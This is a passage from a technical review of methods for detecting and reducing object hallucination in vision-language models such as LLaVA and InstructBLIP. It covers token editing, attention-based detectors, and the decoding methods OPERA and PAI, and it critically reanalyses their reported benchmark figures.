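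### Choosing the layers and the strength

Jiang and colleagues tuned the method on 500 COCO training images whose captions contained at least one hallucination. They tried all 33 × 33 = 1,089 pairings of $l^I$ and $l^T$, with each ranging from the input of the language model to its last layer. They chose the pairing that reduced hallucinations most without lowering the number of real objects in the captions.

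For LLaVA, the best choice was to edit the image tokens at layer 19 with a text vector from layer 21, which cut hallucinated objects by 25.7%. Many other layer pairs also worked, especially in the middle layers. For InstructBLIP, the best layers were 1 and 2, with a reduction of 38.5%, and most other pairs made the model leave out real objects. LLaVA's developers fine-tuned their language model on images, while InstructBLIP's developers left theirs unchanged. Jiang and colleagues guess that fine-tuning brought LLaVA's image tokens closer to the hidden states of words, which may be why more layer pairs worked for it.

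Wang and colleagues later found that when LLaVA-1.5-7B generates an object word, it attends to the image mostly in layers 20 to 27. This fits with layer 19 being the best layer to edit in LLaVA, because an edit there changes the input to those layers without affecting earlier ones.

Jiang and colleagues kept the layers fixed and varied $\alpha$ on the same images. A larger $\alpha$ removed more hallucinations, but at high values the captions became nonsensical and eventually mentioned no objects, real or hallucinated. Such captions would score perfectly if only hallucinations were counted, so Jiang and colleagues chose a value at which the number of real objects mentioned had not fallen.

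### Removed objects and their replacements

The main test of the edit ran ProjectAway on 5,000 COCO training images and used the dataset's labels to identify which objects were hallucinated. An object counted as removed if the new caption no longer mentioned it.

| Objects removed | InstructBLIP | LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated, erased one at a time | 83.3% | 86.0% |
| Hallucinated, erased all at once | 74.3% | 72.8% |
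| Real, erased one at a time | 16.2% | 6.9% |
| Real, erased all at once | 15.0% | 8.3% |

These rates cover only the objects that the edit targeted. Jiang and colleagues' counts of distinct objects per caption, summed over all images, show that the new captions often introduced objects too.

| Edit | Hallucinated, InstructBLIP | Real, InstructBLIP | Hallucinated, LLaVA-1.5 | Real, LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
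| None | 4,545 | 14,178 | 4,372 | 15,053 |
| Erase all hallucinated objects | 2,672 | 14,189 | 3,348 | 15,061 |
| Erase all real objects | 5,078 | 13,864 | 4,583 | 14,826 |

Removing 72.8% of LLaVA's 4,372 hallucinated objects should leave about 1,190. The captions generated after the edit contained 3,348, so roughly 2,160 of these hallucinations were new, or about two for every three removed. For InstructBLIP, the same calculation gives about 1,500 new hallucinations and 3,380 removed. The edit removed about three quarters of its targets in both models, but because of the new hallucinations, the total fell by only 23% for LLaVA and 41% for InstructBLIP.

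The real objects also changed more than their totals show. When ProjectAway targeted all of InstructBLIP's real objects at once, about 2,130 disappeared from the captions, but the total fell by only 314, so around 1,800 other real objects must have taken their place. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the edit removes objects without making the caption less accurate. The totals support this on average, but the edit changes the rest of the caption as well as deleting the targeted objects.

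### Why real objects survive

Jiang and colleagues explain the gap in removal rates by noting that internal confidence is low for hallucinated objects, which suggests that these objects are only weakly present in the image tokens and therefore easier to remove.

*EAZY* (Che, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap by zeroing the eight image tokens that an object word attended to most. About 80% of hallucinated objects disappeared from the new caption, compared with about 10% of real ones. The real objects that disappeared tended to be small or near the edge of the image. This suggests that the spread of the evidence matters as well as its strength, since a large object covers many more than eight tokens.

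One of their examples doesn't fit the idea of weak evidence well, because the hallucinated objects were easy to read from the image tokens, though only in a few places. LLaVA described apples and oranges at a fruit stand that had neither. Three image tokens in an area showing papaya decoded to "apple" and "orange" under the logit lens, and zeroing those three tokens removed both fruits from the caption.

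ProjectAway edits every image token that matches the object's name, so the spread of evidence across patches can't fully explain its results. Real objects may survive the edit because a single text vector captures only part of the evidence for them. For instance, subtracting the vector for "person" could leave most of the evidence in patches that decode to "skier" or "girl". If so, the gap between real and hallucinated objects also depends partly on which types of object are common in each group.

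Weak visual evidence is a poorer explanation for hallucinations that come from the preceding text. When Wang and colleagues masked the regions that LLaVA's hallucinated words attended to most, about a third of the hallucinations remained, and the attention moved elsewhere. They attribute these cases to context, as when a description of a kitchen leads the model to mention a microwave. If ProjectAway only erased visual evidence, it should fail on most of them, yet it removed 86% of LLaVA's hallucinations when it targeted them one at a time. The reversal may explain the difference, because image tokens that point away from "microwave" could make the word less likely even if the text suggested it. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different images and different edits.

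Hallucinated objects may also disappear regardless of what the edit targets. Many are incidental details, such as a handbag or an extra chair, which a model may leave out when it writes a new caption from slightly different hidden states. However, erasing the real objects with the same layers and strength increased the number of hallucinated objects by 12% for InstructBLIP and 5% for LLaVA, so disturbing the image tokens is not enough to lower the total. It could still replace one incidental object with another, and the many new hallucinations suggest that this sometimes happens. Subtracting a random direction instead of $t$ would show how much of the removal rate does not depend on the edit's target.

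### Without knowing which objects are hallucinated

In practice, there are no labels showing which objects are hallucinated, so Jiang and colleagues combine the edit with their detector. The model captions the image, and ProjectAway erases every mentioned object whose internal confidence is below the model's threshold. The model then captions the image again. This requires no training or second model.

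The thresholds also flag some real objects, which Jiang and colleagues accept because real objects usually remain in the caption after the edit. If the detector flagged ten hallucinated and ten real objects in LLaVA's captions, then at the removal rates above, the edit would remove about seven of the hallucinated objects and one of the real ones.

They compared the combination with four ways of choosing the caption's words, using 500 COCO validation images. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next word. Nucleus sampling draws at random from the most probable words, here those that together make up 90% of the probability. Beam search develops several candidate captions in parallel, here five, and keeps the best. OPERA, an earlier method for reducing hallucination, adds a penalty when attention shows a pattern that often precedes hallucinated phrases.

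| Model | Method | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I | Hallucinated objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | Greedy | 57.0% | 23.3% | 512 |
| InstructBLIP | Nucleus | 58.0% | 24.0% | 508 |
| InstructBLIP | Beam search | 53.4% | 14.6% | 564 |
| InstructBLIP | OPERA | 45.6% | 13.9% | 472 |
| InstructBLIP | ProjectAway | 43.8% | 12.5% | 419 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Greedy | 49.2% | 14.2% | 532 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Nucleus | 55.8% | 17.1% | 618 |
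| LLaVA-1.5 | Beam search | 52.4% | 15.0% | 583 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | OPERA | 44.8% | 12.8% | 462 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | ProjectAway | 42.0% | 12.2% | 444 |

The original table has the two CHAIR headings swapped, apparently by mistake. With its headings, unedited InstructBLIP would have a CHAIR_I of 53.4%, but the paper reports 15.0% for that model on the training images.

ProjectAway used beam search to write its captions, so beam search is the fairest baseline. Compared with that baseline, ProjectAway reduced the number of hallucinated objects by 26% for InstructBLIP and 24% for LLaVA. Its advantage over OPERA was 11% for InstructBLIP and only 4% for LLaVA.

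For LLaVA, the reduction in hallucinations matches the 23% that ProjectAway achieved when it was given labels for the hallucinated objects, even though internal confidence is a mediocre detector for this model. The match may be a coincidence, because the images differ. For InstructBLIP, the reduction is smaller without labels (26%) than with them (41%), as expected.

The number of real objects the captions kept isn't reported for this test, but it can be estimated from the other figures. If the counts of hallucinated objects are the ones used to calculate CHAIR_I, InstructBLIP made about 564 / 0.146 = 3,860 object mentions with beam search and 419 / 0.125 = 3,350 after the edit. Subtracting the hallucinations leaves about 3,300 correct mentions before and 2,930 after, a drop of 11%. For LLaVA, the drop is about 3%. Some of the lost mentions may have been repeats of the same object, so the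 captions may have lost less information than these percentages imply. Even so, part of InstructBLIP's improvement probably comes from mentioning objects less often.

Jiang and colleagues did report recall for two newer models, on the same 500 images. They chose the settings for these models from individual examples and from values that had worked before, without repeating the search over layers. They used image layer 24, text layer 22 and $\alpha = 2$, which flips the sign of each token's component along $t$.

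| Model | Method | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | Beam search | 23.8% | 6.8% | 63.12% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | ProjectAway | 17.2% | 5.52% | 63.12% |
| Cambrian-1-8B | Beam search | 9.2% | 3.27% | 53.28% |
| Cambrian-1-8B | ProjectAway | 6.6% | 2.7% | 53.28% |

The number of captions with a hallucination fell from 119 to 86 for LLaVA-NeXT and from 46 to 33 for Cambrian-1. The relative improvement in CHAIR_S is 28% for both, but for Cambrian-1 that is a difference of only 13 captions. Recall is unchanged to two decimal places in both models, which is the best evidence that ProjectAway can reduce hallucination without losing content. This is odd, though, because the captions gained and lost many real objects in the earlier experiment.

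### Side effects in individual captions

Jiang and colleagues applied the method with InstructBLIP to photographs and artworks from LLaVA-Bench, a set of 24 varied images. For a view of a lake with a wooden pier, the boats disappeared from the caption as intended, and the rest of the description stayed nearly the same.

The edit worked less well on an aerial view of a coastline. The first caption described several boats on the water and four people near the water's edge. The caption after the edit left out the boats and people but added several cars, described in similarly speculative terms as "likely parked or driving along the coastal road".

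Other edits changed parts of the caption that they didn't target. InstructBLIP first described one COCO photograph as a young woman on a bench talking on her phone. After the edit, it described a young man on a railing with a backpack. At least one caption is wrong about the person, but CHAIR can't detect the change because it counts "man" and "woman" as the same object type. In a LLaVA caption of a kitchen, an edit changed the number of burners on the stove from two to four and added a clock on the wall above it. CHAIR would check the clock but not the number of burners.

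The method can also target attributes. Jiang and colleagues show examples in which InstructBLIP answered a question with the wrong colour or number, then answered correctly after they erased the wrong answer from the image tokens. They selected these examples to illustrate the idea and report no success rate. They did not test removing whole sentences or relations between objects, which they expect to be harder.

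### Use in later work

Later papers have used the detector more often than the edit. Che et al. and Wang et al. both compare their own detectors with internal confidence, but neither includes ProjectAway among the methods for reducing hallucination.

Che and colleagues also tested OPERA on LLaVA-1.5, with the same prompt and their own sample of 500 COCO images, so their method can be compared indirectly with ProjectAway. OPERA's CHAIR_S was 45.4% in their test and 44.8% in Jiang and colleagues' test, so the conditions were probably similar. Che and colleagues' method reached 38.8%, compared with 42.0% for ProjectAway. Differences between the image samples could explain part of that gap, and neither experiment is an independent check of ProjectAway's results.

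Other methods keep the projection but replace the text vector of a single word with directions learned from many examples. These directions don't depend on a list of suspect objects, so the model can apply the edit while it writes its first caption.

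## What attention to the image reveals

Attention weights show how much the model draws on the image tokens when it generates each word. A word that comes from the preceding text may need little attention to the image, so low image attention would be a warning sign of hallucination. Detectors based on this idea need little extra computation because the model already computes the attention weights.

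### The summed visual attention ratio

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one that developed internal confidence, tested the idea in *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models*. Let $V$ be the set of image tokens, and let $\alpha_{tj}^{(l,g)}$ be the weight that attention head $g$ in layer $l$ places on token $j$ for the object word at position $t$. The head's visual attention ratio is the share of its attention that goes to the image:

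$$\text{VAR}_t^{(l,g)} = \sum_{j \in V} \alpha_{tj}^{(l,g)}$$

The summed visual attention ratio (SVAR) averages this share over the $H$ heads of each layer and adds up the layers from 5 to 18:

$$\text{SVAR}_t = \sum_{l=5}^{18} \frac{1}{H} \sum_{g=1}^{H} \text{VAR}_t^{(l,g)}$$

The sum covers 14 layers, so SVAR would be 14 if all attention went to the image and 0 if none did.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues based their choice of layers on LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose layers they number from 0 to 31. Attention to the image is consistently high in layers 5 to 26, but the image tokens don't decode to words that match their patches until about layer 19. They infer that layers 5 to 18 gather visual information into the object word's hidden state, and that layers 19 to 26 interpret it. A failure to gather enough information should therefore show up in layers 5 to 18.

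LLaVA described 2,000 COCO images, producing 4,397 real and 1,842 hallucinated object mentions. The mean SVAR was 1.70 for real objects and 1.25 for hallucinated ones, or about 12% and 9% of attention on the image per layer. The gap is small in absolute terms, but the reported t-statistic of 32.4 implies that it is about 0.9 standard deviations. If both groups of scores follow a bell curve, a random real object outscores a random hallucinated one about 74% of the time, which matches the paper's AUROC of 74%. That AUROC was 8.8% better than the one for internal confidence on the same mentions. The paper also reports an average precision of 88%, but real objects were the positives, so chance was 70%.

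The difference was in the same direction in three other models, two of which needed an adapted layer range. It was smallest relative to the total in Shikra, where the averages were 5.86 and 5.43 over 11 layers. About half of Shikra's attention goes to the image whether or not the object is there, and SVAR did no better than internal confidence on that model.

A small neural network trained on the separate ratios of all heads in layers 5 to 18 raised the AUROC for LLaVA to 90.2%. Training on other layers worked nearly as well, with AUROCs of 89.6% for layers 0 to 4, 87.3% for layers 19 to 26 and 84.3% for layers 27 to 31. If hallucination began with a failure to gather visual information in layers 5 to 18, one would expect those layers to have a larger advantage.

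Heatmaps suggest that real and hallucinated objects also differ in where the attention heads attend. When LLaVA correctly wrote "bus", its heads attended to various parts of the bus, but when it hallucinated "people", different heads attended to different objects. Jiang, Chen and colleagues suggest that the word's hidden state then mixes information from several objects. The evidence consists of individual examples. SVAR and the trained network could not use this pattern because they measure only how much attention the image receives, not where it falls.

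### Attention to the words already written

In *PAS*, Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues (2025) hypothesise that an object word is likely to be a hallucination if it depends heavily on the caption written so far (which they call the "prelim") and only weakly on the image.

One of their tests of the hypothesis doesn't involve attention. It replaces the image with others and checks whether the object word becomes less likely. Let $z(y_t \mid v)$ be the model's score for the object word before the softmax, given image $v$ and the caption so far. Let $R$ be a set of reference images chosen to cover every object type. The test computes

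$$s_{\text{swap}} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} z(y_t \mid r) - z(y_t \mid v)$$

If the model bases an object word on the image, swapping the image should lower the word's score sharply and make $s_{\text{swap}}$ strongly negative. If the score for "bottle" hardly changes, the word probably came from the text. On COCO captions, this measure reached an AUROC of 76.6% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, 79.0% for Shikra and 88.1% for MiniGPT-4, which is good evidence for the hypothesis. But COCO has 80 object types, so every object word requires 80 extra runs of the model.

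The Prelim Attention Score (PAS) is a cheap substitute. With $C_t$ for the caption tokens before position $t$, it adds up the attention they receive in the model's first layer, numbered 0:

$$s_{\text{PAS}}(t) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{g=1}^{H}\sum_{j \in C_t} \alpha_{tj}^{(0,g)}$$

A higher score means a greater risk of hallucination. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues compared PAS with earlier detectors on 5,000 COCO images. The values are AUROC in percent.

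| Detector | LLaVA-1.5-7B | MiniGPT-4 | Shikra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood | 56.5 | 62.1 | 54.3 |
| Entropy | 71.7 | 69.8 | 71.4 |
| Internal confidence | 75.1 | 76.4 | 76.0 |
| GLSim | 64.1 | 63.6 | 67.8 |
| SVAR | 81.5 | 88.0 | 71.9 |
| PAS | 84.2 | 85.6 | 84.5 |

PAS was the most consistent detector, and it did equally well on Pascal VOC, a collection with 20 object types. On LLaVA and Shikra, GLSim scored 15 to 20 points lower than in Park and Li's own test. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues used the published settings when available, so these may not transfer well to a new prompt or sample.

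Another comparison weakens the explanation for why PAS works. Each head splits its attention among the image, the instruction, the caption so far and a marker that opens the sequence. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues tested each share as a detector, reversing the scores where necessary. In LLaVA's first layer, the AUROC was 84.2% for the caption, 84.1% for the image, 83.9% for the instruction and 83.1% for the opening marker. The marker is the same for every image, so it isn't obvious why attention to it should reveal what the model saw. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues argue that the caption is a stronger signal than the image because its average over three models is higher, 84.8% against 82.1%, but nearly all of that difference comes from Shikra.

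The choice of layer also weakens their explanation. In the first layer, an object word's query depends only on the word itself and possibly its position, because no earlier layer has added information from the image. A score from this layer can hardly show that the model relied on the text after failing to use the image. The score could instead reflect which word the model wrote, since some objects are hallucinated more often than others, or how much text came before that word.

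### How the attention map shifts between layers

SVAR and PAS sum attention into a single total. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces CADMP, a detector that instead measures how the distribution of attention over the image changes from each layer to the next.

For each layer, CADMP averages the attention on every image token over all heads and rescales the result to sum to 1. This gives a map $p_l$, where $p_l(j)$ is the share on image token $j$. The drift between two adjacent layers is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions:

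$$K_l = \sum_{j \in V} p_l(j) \log \frac{p_l(j)}{p_{l-1}(j)}$$

If the map doesn't change, $K_l$ is 0. Suppose an image had only two patches, and attention went from an even split to 90% on the first patch. The drift would be $0.9 \log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 \log(0.1/0.5)$, or about 0.37.

When Qwen2.5-VL-7B described 5,000 COCO images, hallucinated objects had more drift than real ones in the middle layers, especially layers 8 to 16. Wen and colleagues interpret this as unstable visual grounding.

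CADMP then checks whether the word depends on the regions that the model attended to:

1. Find the layer with the largest drift and take the attention map from the layer just before it.
2. Cover the 30% of the image with the most attention in grey.
3. Run the model again with the same preceding text and see how far the probability of the object word falls.

A small drop in probability suggests that the word didn't depend on those regions. A small neural network combines the drift values (31 for LLaVA-1.5-7B) with the probabilities before and after masking and the difference between them. Unlike SVAR and PAS, CADMP therefore needs labelled training data. Wen and colleagues kept all objects from the same image in the same part of the data, so the network wasn't tested on images it had seen during training.

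The table shows AUROC in percent on COCO captions. DHCP is an earlier detector that also learns from attention patterns.

| Detector | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL-2.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 72.6 | 65.4 | 62.4 |
| Internal confidence | 76.5 | 66.1 | 72.7 |
| SVAR | 80.9 | 74.2 | 82.5 |
| DHCP | 81.8 | 72.0 | 78.8 |
| CADMP, masking only | 72.8 | 66.1 | 57.8 |
| CADMP, drift only | 85.7 | 80.3 | 86.3 |
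| CADMP, complete | 87.4 | 82.6 | 87.1 |

Most of the performance comes from drift. The masking check adds only 1 to 2 points, and on its own it performs about as well as the negative log-likelihood, which reached 71.5%, 63.6% and 61.8% on the same models without any masking. The check is probably weak because many hallucinations also depend on the attended regions. When Wang and colleagues masked those regions for LLaVA, two thirds of the hallucinations disappeared. If the model mistakes a blurry shape for a bowl, covering the shape lowers the probability of the word "bowl", much as covering a real bowl would.

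The useful information is spread over the layers, and there is also limited support for the idea that a sudden shift signals a hallucination. On LLaVA, the network reached 88.0% with the full sequence of drifts, 78.2% with only their average and 72.7% with only the largest. All three versions apparently kept the masking probabilities, which scored 72.8% by themselves, so the size of the largest drift seems to have added nothing.

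The gain in AUROC also comes with little improvement in accuracy on some models. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, CADMP classified 87.6% of mentions correctly, while the six detectors it was compared with scored between 86.6% and 86.9%. Scores this close together probably reflect the share of real objects in the data, which is the accuracy a detector would get by never flagging anything.

On POPE's yes-or-no questions, CADMP did no better than plain entropy overall. It scored slightly higher on LLaVA (81.4% against 81.1%) and Qwen2.5-VL (82.5% against 80.8%) but lower on InternVL (81.1% against 83.2%). Training on POPE and testing on Pascal VOC lowered its AUROC for LLaVA from 94.9% to 86.7%, so part of what the network learns is specific to the dataset.

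### Equal attention, different content

Wang and colleagues dispute the premise that hallucinated objects receive too little visual attention. They had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 COCO images and measured its attention at every layer. For object words, attention to the image was high in the first one or two layers, then fell below attention to text up to layer 19. It dominated in layers 20 to 27 and declined again at the end. Other words drew little attention to the image after the first layers.

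In layers 20 to 27, where the image dominates, the average attention to it was about the same for real and hallucinated objects. Wang and colleagues found the same in the corresponding layers of LLaVA-1.5-13B, Shikra and Qwen2-VL-7B. In these layers, attention was also concentrated on particular regions for both kinds of object.

For a real object, the logit lens usually decoded the regions the model attended to into the object's name or a piece of it, but for a hallucinated object it decoded them into something else. When LLaVA hallucinated a handbag, it attended to folds in clothing that decoded to "bottle". For a hallucinated bicycle, it attended to distant grass that decoded to "truck" or "motor".

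In other cases, the attended region decoded correctly but had nothing to do with the hallucinated word. The model hallucinated a microwave while attending to a region that decoded to "vent", and a chair while attending to a lamp. Wang and colleagues attribute these cases to context. They think the model attends to some part of the image only because it has learned to do so before naming any object. If they are right, high attention to the image doesn't show that the model used what it found there.

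### The logit-lens consistency check

The finding leads to a detector that combines attention with the logit lens. Attention selects the patches, and the logit lens shows whether they support the word. For each word in a caption from LLaVA-1.5-7B, the check works as follows:

1. Average the word's total attention to the image over layers 20 to 27. Continue only if this is above 0.15 and the word is a noun, since other words rarely name objects.
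2. Select the three image tokens that receive the most attention in those layers.
3. Apply the logit lens to each one and keep only its most probable word.
4. Compare the three results with the object word, using WordNet, a database of word meanings, to measure similarity. A score above 0.8 counts as a match, so "vehicle" can support "car". A piece of a matching word also counts.
5. If none of the three matches, flag the object as a hallucination.

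Suppose the model writes "suitcase" and the selected tokens decode to "suit", "floor" and "lug". "Suit" and "lug" are pieces of "suitcase" and "luggage", so the suitcase passes the check. If the model also writes "cell phone" and the tokens decode to "floor", "book" and "shadow", the check flags the phone because none of them match.

A stray match anywhere in the image can raise internal confidence, but the consistency check uses evidence only from the places the model attended to while writing the word. Wang and colleagues compared these two methods, SVAR, and a score based on output probabilities, using descriptions that LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote for 500 COCO images.

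| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output uncertainty | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Internal confidence | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| SVAR | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Logit-lens consistency check | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

These values depend on the share of hallucinations in the test data. In Wang and colleagues' captions, about 20% of LLaVA's object mentions were hallucinated. At that rate, SVAR's precision and recall would mean it caught 72% of hallucinations while wrongly flagging only 10% of real objects, which is much better than its AUROC on LLaVA in any of the other studies would suggest. With equal numbers of real and hallucinated objects, it would have wrongly flagged 39% of real objects, which fits those studies well. The test set was therefore probably balanced.

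On a balanced set, flagging every object gives an F1 of 0.67, so the scores of 0.68 for SVAR and internal confidence are poor. The consistency check is clearly better, but its precision would fall in ordinary use, where hallucinations are less common. It would have caught 80% of hallucinations and wrongly flagged 22% of real objects. At those rates, 100 mentions with 20 hallucinations would produce 16 correct flags and about 17 false alarms.

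The number of selected tokens also affects the result. With one token, recall was 0.85 but precision was 0.59, because a real object failed the check whenever its best patch decoded to something else. With five, precision rose to 0.81 and recall fell to 0.67. Three tokens gave the best F1, which is identical to the score in the main comparison, so Wang and colleagues seem to have chosen the setting on the test data. This probably inflates the check's score a little, but every other setting they tried still had an F1 of at least 0.70.

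The check works less well on other models. Its F1 was 0.76 for LLaVA-1.5-13B, 0.72 for Shikra and 0.70 for Qwen2-VL-7B. In Qwen2-VL, image tokens decode to meaningful words only in the last one or two layers, so the logit lens is of little use in the layers where the model attends most to the image. The check also fails when a misleading patch decodes to the hallucinated object, as in Che and colleagues' fruit stand example.

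### Why attention strength can still predict hallucination

Three groups found that SVAR works, even though it should not if real and hallucinated objects receive equal attention. This is partly because the two findings concern different layers. Wang and colleagues number LLaVA's layers from 1, while Jiang, Chen and colleagues number them from 0. In the same numbering, SVAR covers layers 6 to 19 and the equal-attention result covers layers 20 to 27.

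This doesn't fully settle the matter, because Wang and colleagues also describe the attention curves for the two kinds of object as highly similar across the whole model. But the gap that SVAR relies on is only about three percentage points per layer, which is easy to miss on curves drawn on a scale from 0 to 1. Equal averages can also hide differences between heads. The network that Jiang, Chen and colleagues trained on individual heads reached 87.3% using the same layers in which Wang and colleagues found equal attention.

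Caption position could also explain the gap. As a caption grows, the same total attention is divided among more tokens. Suppose LLaVA's input had 576 image tokens and 50 instruction tokens, and every token received an equal share. After 10 caption tokens, the image would get 91% of the attention and the caption 2%. After 90, the image would get 80% and the caption 13%. Real attention is far less even, but it shifts in the same direction. If hallucinations tend to come later in captions, they will have lower SVAR and higher PAS even if the model processes them exactly like real objects. This would also explain why all four shares of first-layer attention detect hallucinations about equally well.

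*HaloProbe* (2026) supports this explanation. It reports that attention to the image falls with token position for both real and hallucinated objects. Averaged over all positions, attention is higher for real objects, as in the SVAR study, but at the same position it is higher for hallucinated ones. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which the trend in the combined data is the opposite of the trend within each group.

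Suppose, for example, that real objects receive 20% of attention early in a caption and 10% late, while hallucinated objects receive 22% and 12%. If 80% of real objects but only 20% of hallucinated ones come early, real objects average 18% overall and hallucinated ones 14%. A detector that flags low attention would work on these captions, but only because low attention indicates a late position. Chen and colleagues found that position alone performs about as well as the internal detectors, and that both SVAR and PAS correlate strongly with it.

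POPE provides a rough check on the effect of position, because the answer to a yes-or-no question comes at the start of the reply. In Wen and colleagues' tests, SVAR's AUROC dropped from 80.9% on captions to 70.2% on POPE for LLaVA, from 74.2% to 70.1% for Qwen2.5-VL and from 82.5% to 62.5% for InternVL. Position can't explain SVAR's remaining ability to detect hallucinations on POPE. But the drop may have other causes, since SVAR was designed for object names and "yes" isn't one.

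It is less clear why position doesn't also produce a gap in layers 20 to 27. Hallucinated objects receive more attention than real ones at the same position, and in these layers this may cancel the effect of their later position. Comparing real and hallucinated objects at matched positions, layer by layer, would test this.

### Attention sinks

Attention can also be high on tokens that hold no useful information. A head's weights must sum to 1 even when no token is relevant, and much of the weight often ends up on a few tokens with little content, called attention sinks. The token that marks the start of the sequence is a common sink, and an image token from a patch of blank wall can also be one.

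Sinks among the image tokens affect each detector differently. They raise SVAR without adding visual evidence. For example, a word with 12% of its attention on the image may have 10% on a blank wall and only 2% on anything informative. In CADMP, attention that moves on or off a sink counts as drift even if attention to the object is stable. In the consistency check, sinks can take some or all of the three selected places and make a real object fail, because a blank patch doesn't decode to the object's name. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that sinks may add noise to their check, and note that existing methods can identify and filter them.

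Sinks may also explain why attention located objects less accurately than the logit lens in Park and Li's experiments, and they could contribute to the equal-attention finding. If a fixed share of attention goes to sinks for every object word, total attention will differ less between real and hallucinated objects than attention to informative patches does.

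## Changing attention and masking attended regions

Sinks also form in the text a model writes. In *OPERA*, Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023) noticed that many hallucinations begin within ten tokens of a full stop, quotation mark or similar token that draws heavy attention from later tokens. They call these summary tokens. They think the model condenses what it has written into them and continues from this summary, neglecting the image.

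The evidence is that hallucinations become more common as summary tokens accumulate in a caption. But these tokens accumulate only as the caption gets longer, so this comparison can't separate their effect from the effect of position in the caption.

OPERA changes which caption the model keeps without changing the attention weights. It runs beam search and examines the attention among recently written tokens in each candidate caption. It multiplies these weights by 50, then takes the product of the scaled weights in each token's column of the attention map. Four weights of 0.04 give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16, while four weights of 0.01 give about 0.06. OPERA subtracts the largest product from the candidate's score, so captions that rely heavily on one token are less likely to be kept. If the same token repeatedly has the largest product, OPERA returns to it and chooses a different next word.

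CHAIR_S fell from 48.8% with ordinary beam search to 44.6% on LLaVA-1.5-7B, and from 50.4% to 36.2% on Shikra. With the penalty alone, it fell to 45.2% and 41.8%, so the penalty accounts for more than half of the improvement in both models. The penalty covers only attention between words of the caption, so it doesn't involve checking the image.

### Raising attention to the image

Liu, Zheng and Chen (2024), in *Paying More Attention to Image*, change the attention weights themselves. In an initial experiment, they cut captions off just before a hallucinated object, removed the image and let the model continue. In a substantial share of cases, the model named the same object within ten tokens. They call this text inertia, and their method, PAI, counters it in two steps.

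The first step acts on attention scores before the softmax. Let $s_{tj}$ be the score that the current token $t$ gives image token $j$ in one head. PAI replaces it with

$$s'_{tj} = s_{tj} + \alpha\,|s_{tj}|$$

and leaves the scores of text tokens unchanged. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a score of 2 becomes 3, which multiplies the patch's weight relative to any text token by $e$, or about 2.7. A score of 0 stays the same. Liu and colleagues argue that heads with little attention to the image therefore change less. That isn't quite right, because a score of −2 becomes −1 and gains the same factor of 2.7. PAI skips the early layers and starts once the hidden states have stabilised.

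The second step runs the model again without the image and compares the two sets of word scores:

$$z' = \gamma\, z_{\text{image}} - (\gamma - 1)\, z_{\text{no image}}$$

Suppose "microwave" scores 10 with the image and 11 without it, while "stove" scores 10 and 6. With $\gamma = 1.1$, the value Liu and colleagues used, the adjusted scores are 9.9 for "microwave" and 10.4 for "stove".

With greedy decoding, PAI lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIR_S from 46.6% to 24.8%. Separate runs with $\gamma = 1.1$ show that the result depends heavily on $\alpha$. F1 here is calculated over the objects in the captions.

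| α | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without PAI | 46.2% | 13.8% | 75.9% |
| 0.2 | 47.4% | 13.6% | 76.9% |
| 0.4 | 42.4% | 12.4% | 76.9% |
| 0.5 | 24.6% | 6.8% | 74.7% |
| 0.6 | 7.8% | 4.8% | 62.6% |

The image-free comparison seems to contribute little on this model. It was active in the run with $\alpha = 0.2$, which did no better than unmodified LLaVA, and raising $\gamma$ to 2.0 hardly changed CHAIR_S. Most of the improvement appears between $\alpha = 0.4$ and $0.5$, just as F1 begins to fall. If we treat CHAIR_I as the share of wrong objects, the F1 scores imply a recall of roughly 68% without PAI, 62% at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 47% at $\alpha = 0.6$. Liu and colleagues stopped the experiment at $\alpha = 0.7$ because the responses broke down.

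### Aligning the heads in the middle layers

Jiang, Chen and colleagues, who developed SVAR, suspected that hallucinations arise when different heads attend to different objects. Their remedy gives every head in a layer the same boost for a given patch. With $s_{tj}^{(l,g)}$ for the score in head $g$ of layer $l$, the new score is

$$s_{tj}'^{(l,g)} = s_{tj}^{(l,g)} + \alpha\,\frac{1}{H}\sum_{g'=1}^{H}\left|s_{tj}^{(l,g')}\right|$$

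For LLaVA-1.5, they applied this in layers 5 to 18 with $\alpha = 0.5$. Suppose a layer has two heads that give a patch of a bus scores of 3 and 1. The average absolute score is 2, so multiplying by $\alpha$ raises both scores by 1. A patch of road with scores of 0.5 and −0.5 gains only 0.25 in each head. The boost is meant to favour patches that many heads attend to, but because it uses absolute values, a patch with scores of −3 and −1 gains as much as the bus patch, even though both heads gave it low scores.

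On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the method lowered CHAIR_S from 53.0% to 25.0%, about the same as PAI's 24.2% in the same test. It did better than PAI on LLaVA-1.5-13B (25.8% against 33.0%) and Shikra (23.8% against 38.6%), although Shikra's F1 was also lower (72.7% against 76.2%). The method doesn't need a second run without the image.

Most of the benefit comes late in the caption. When Jiang, Chen and colleagues limited LLaVA-1.5-7B to 64 tokens, their method reached 18.2%, compared with 23.8% for greedy decoding and 17.6% for beam search. With a limit of 512 tokens, greedy decoding and beam search both exceeded 50%. The boost may keep later words more consistent with the image or make the model add fewer new objects.

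### Masking what the model attended to

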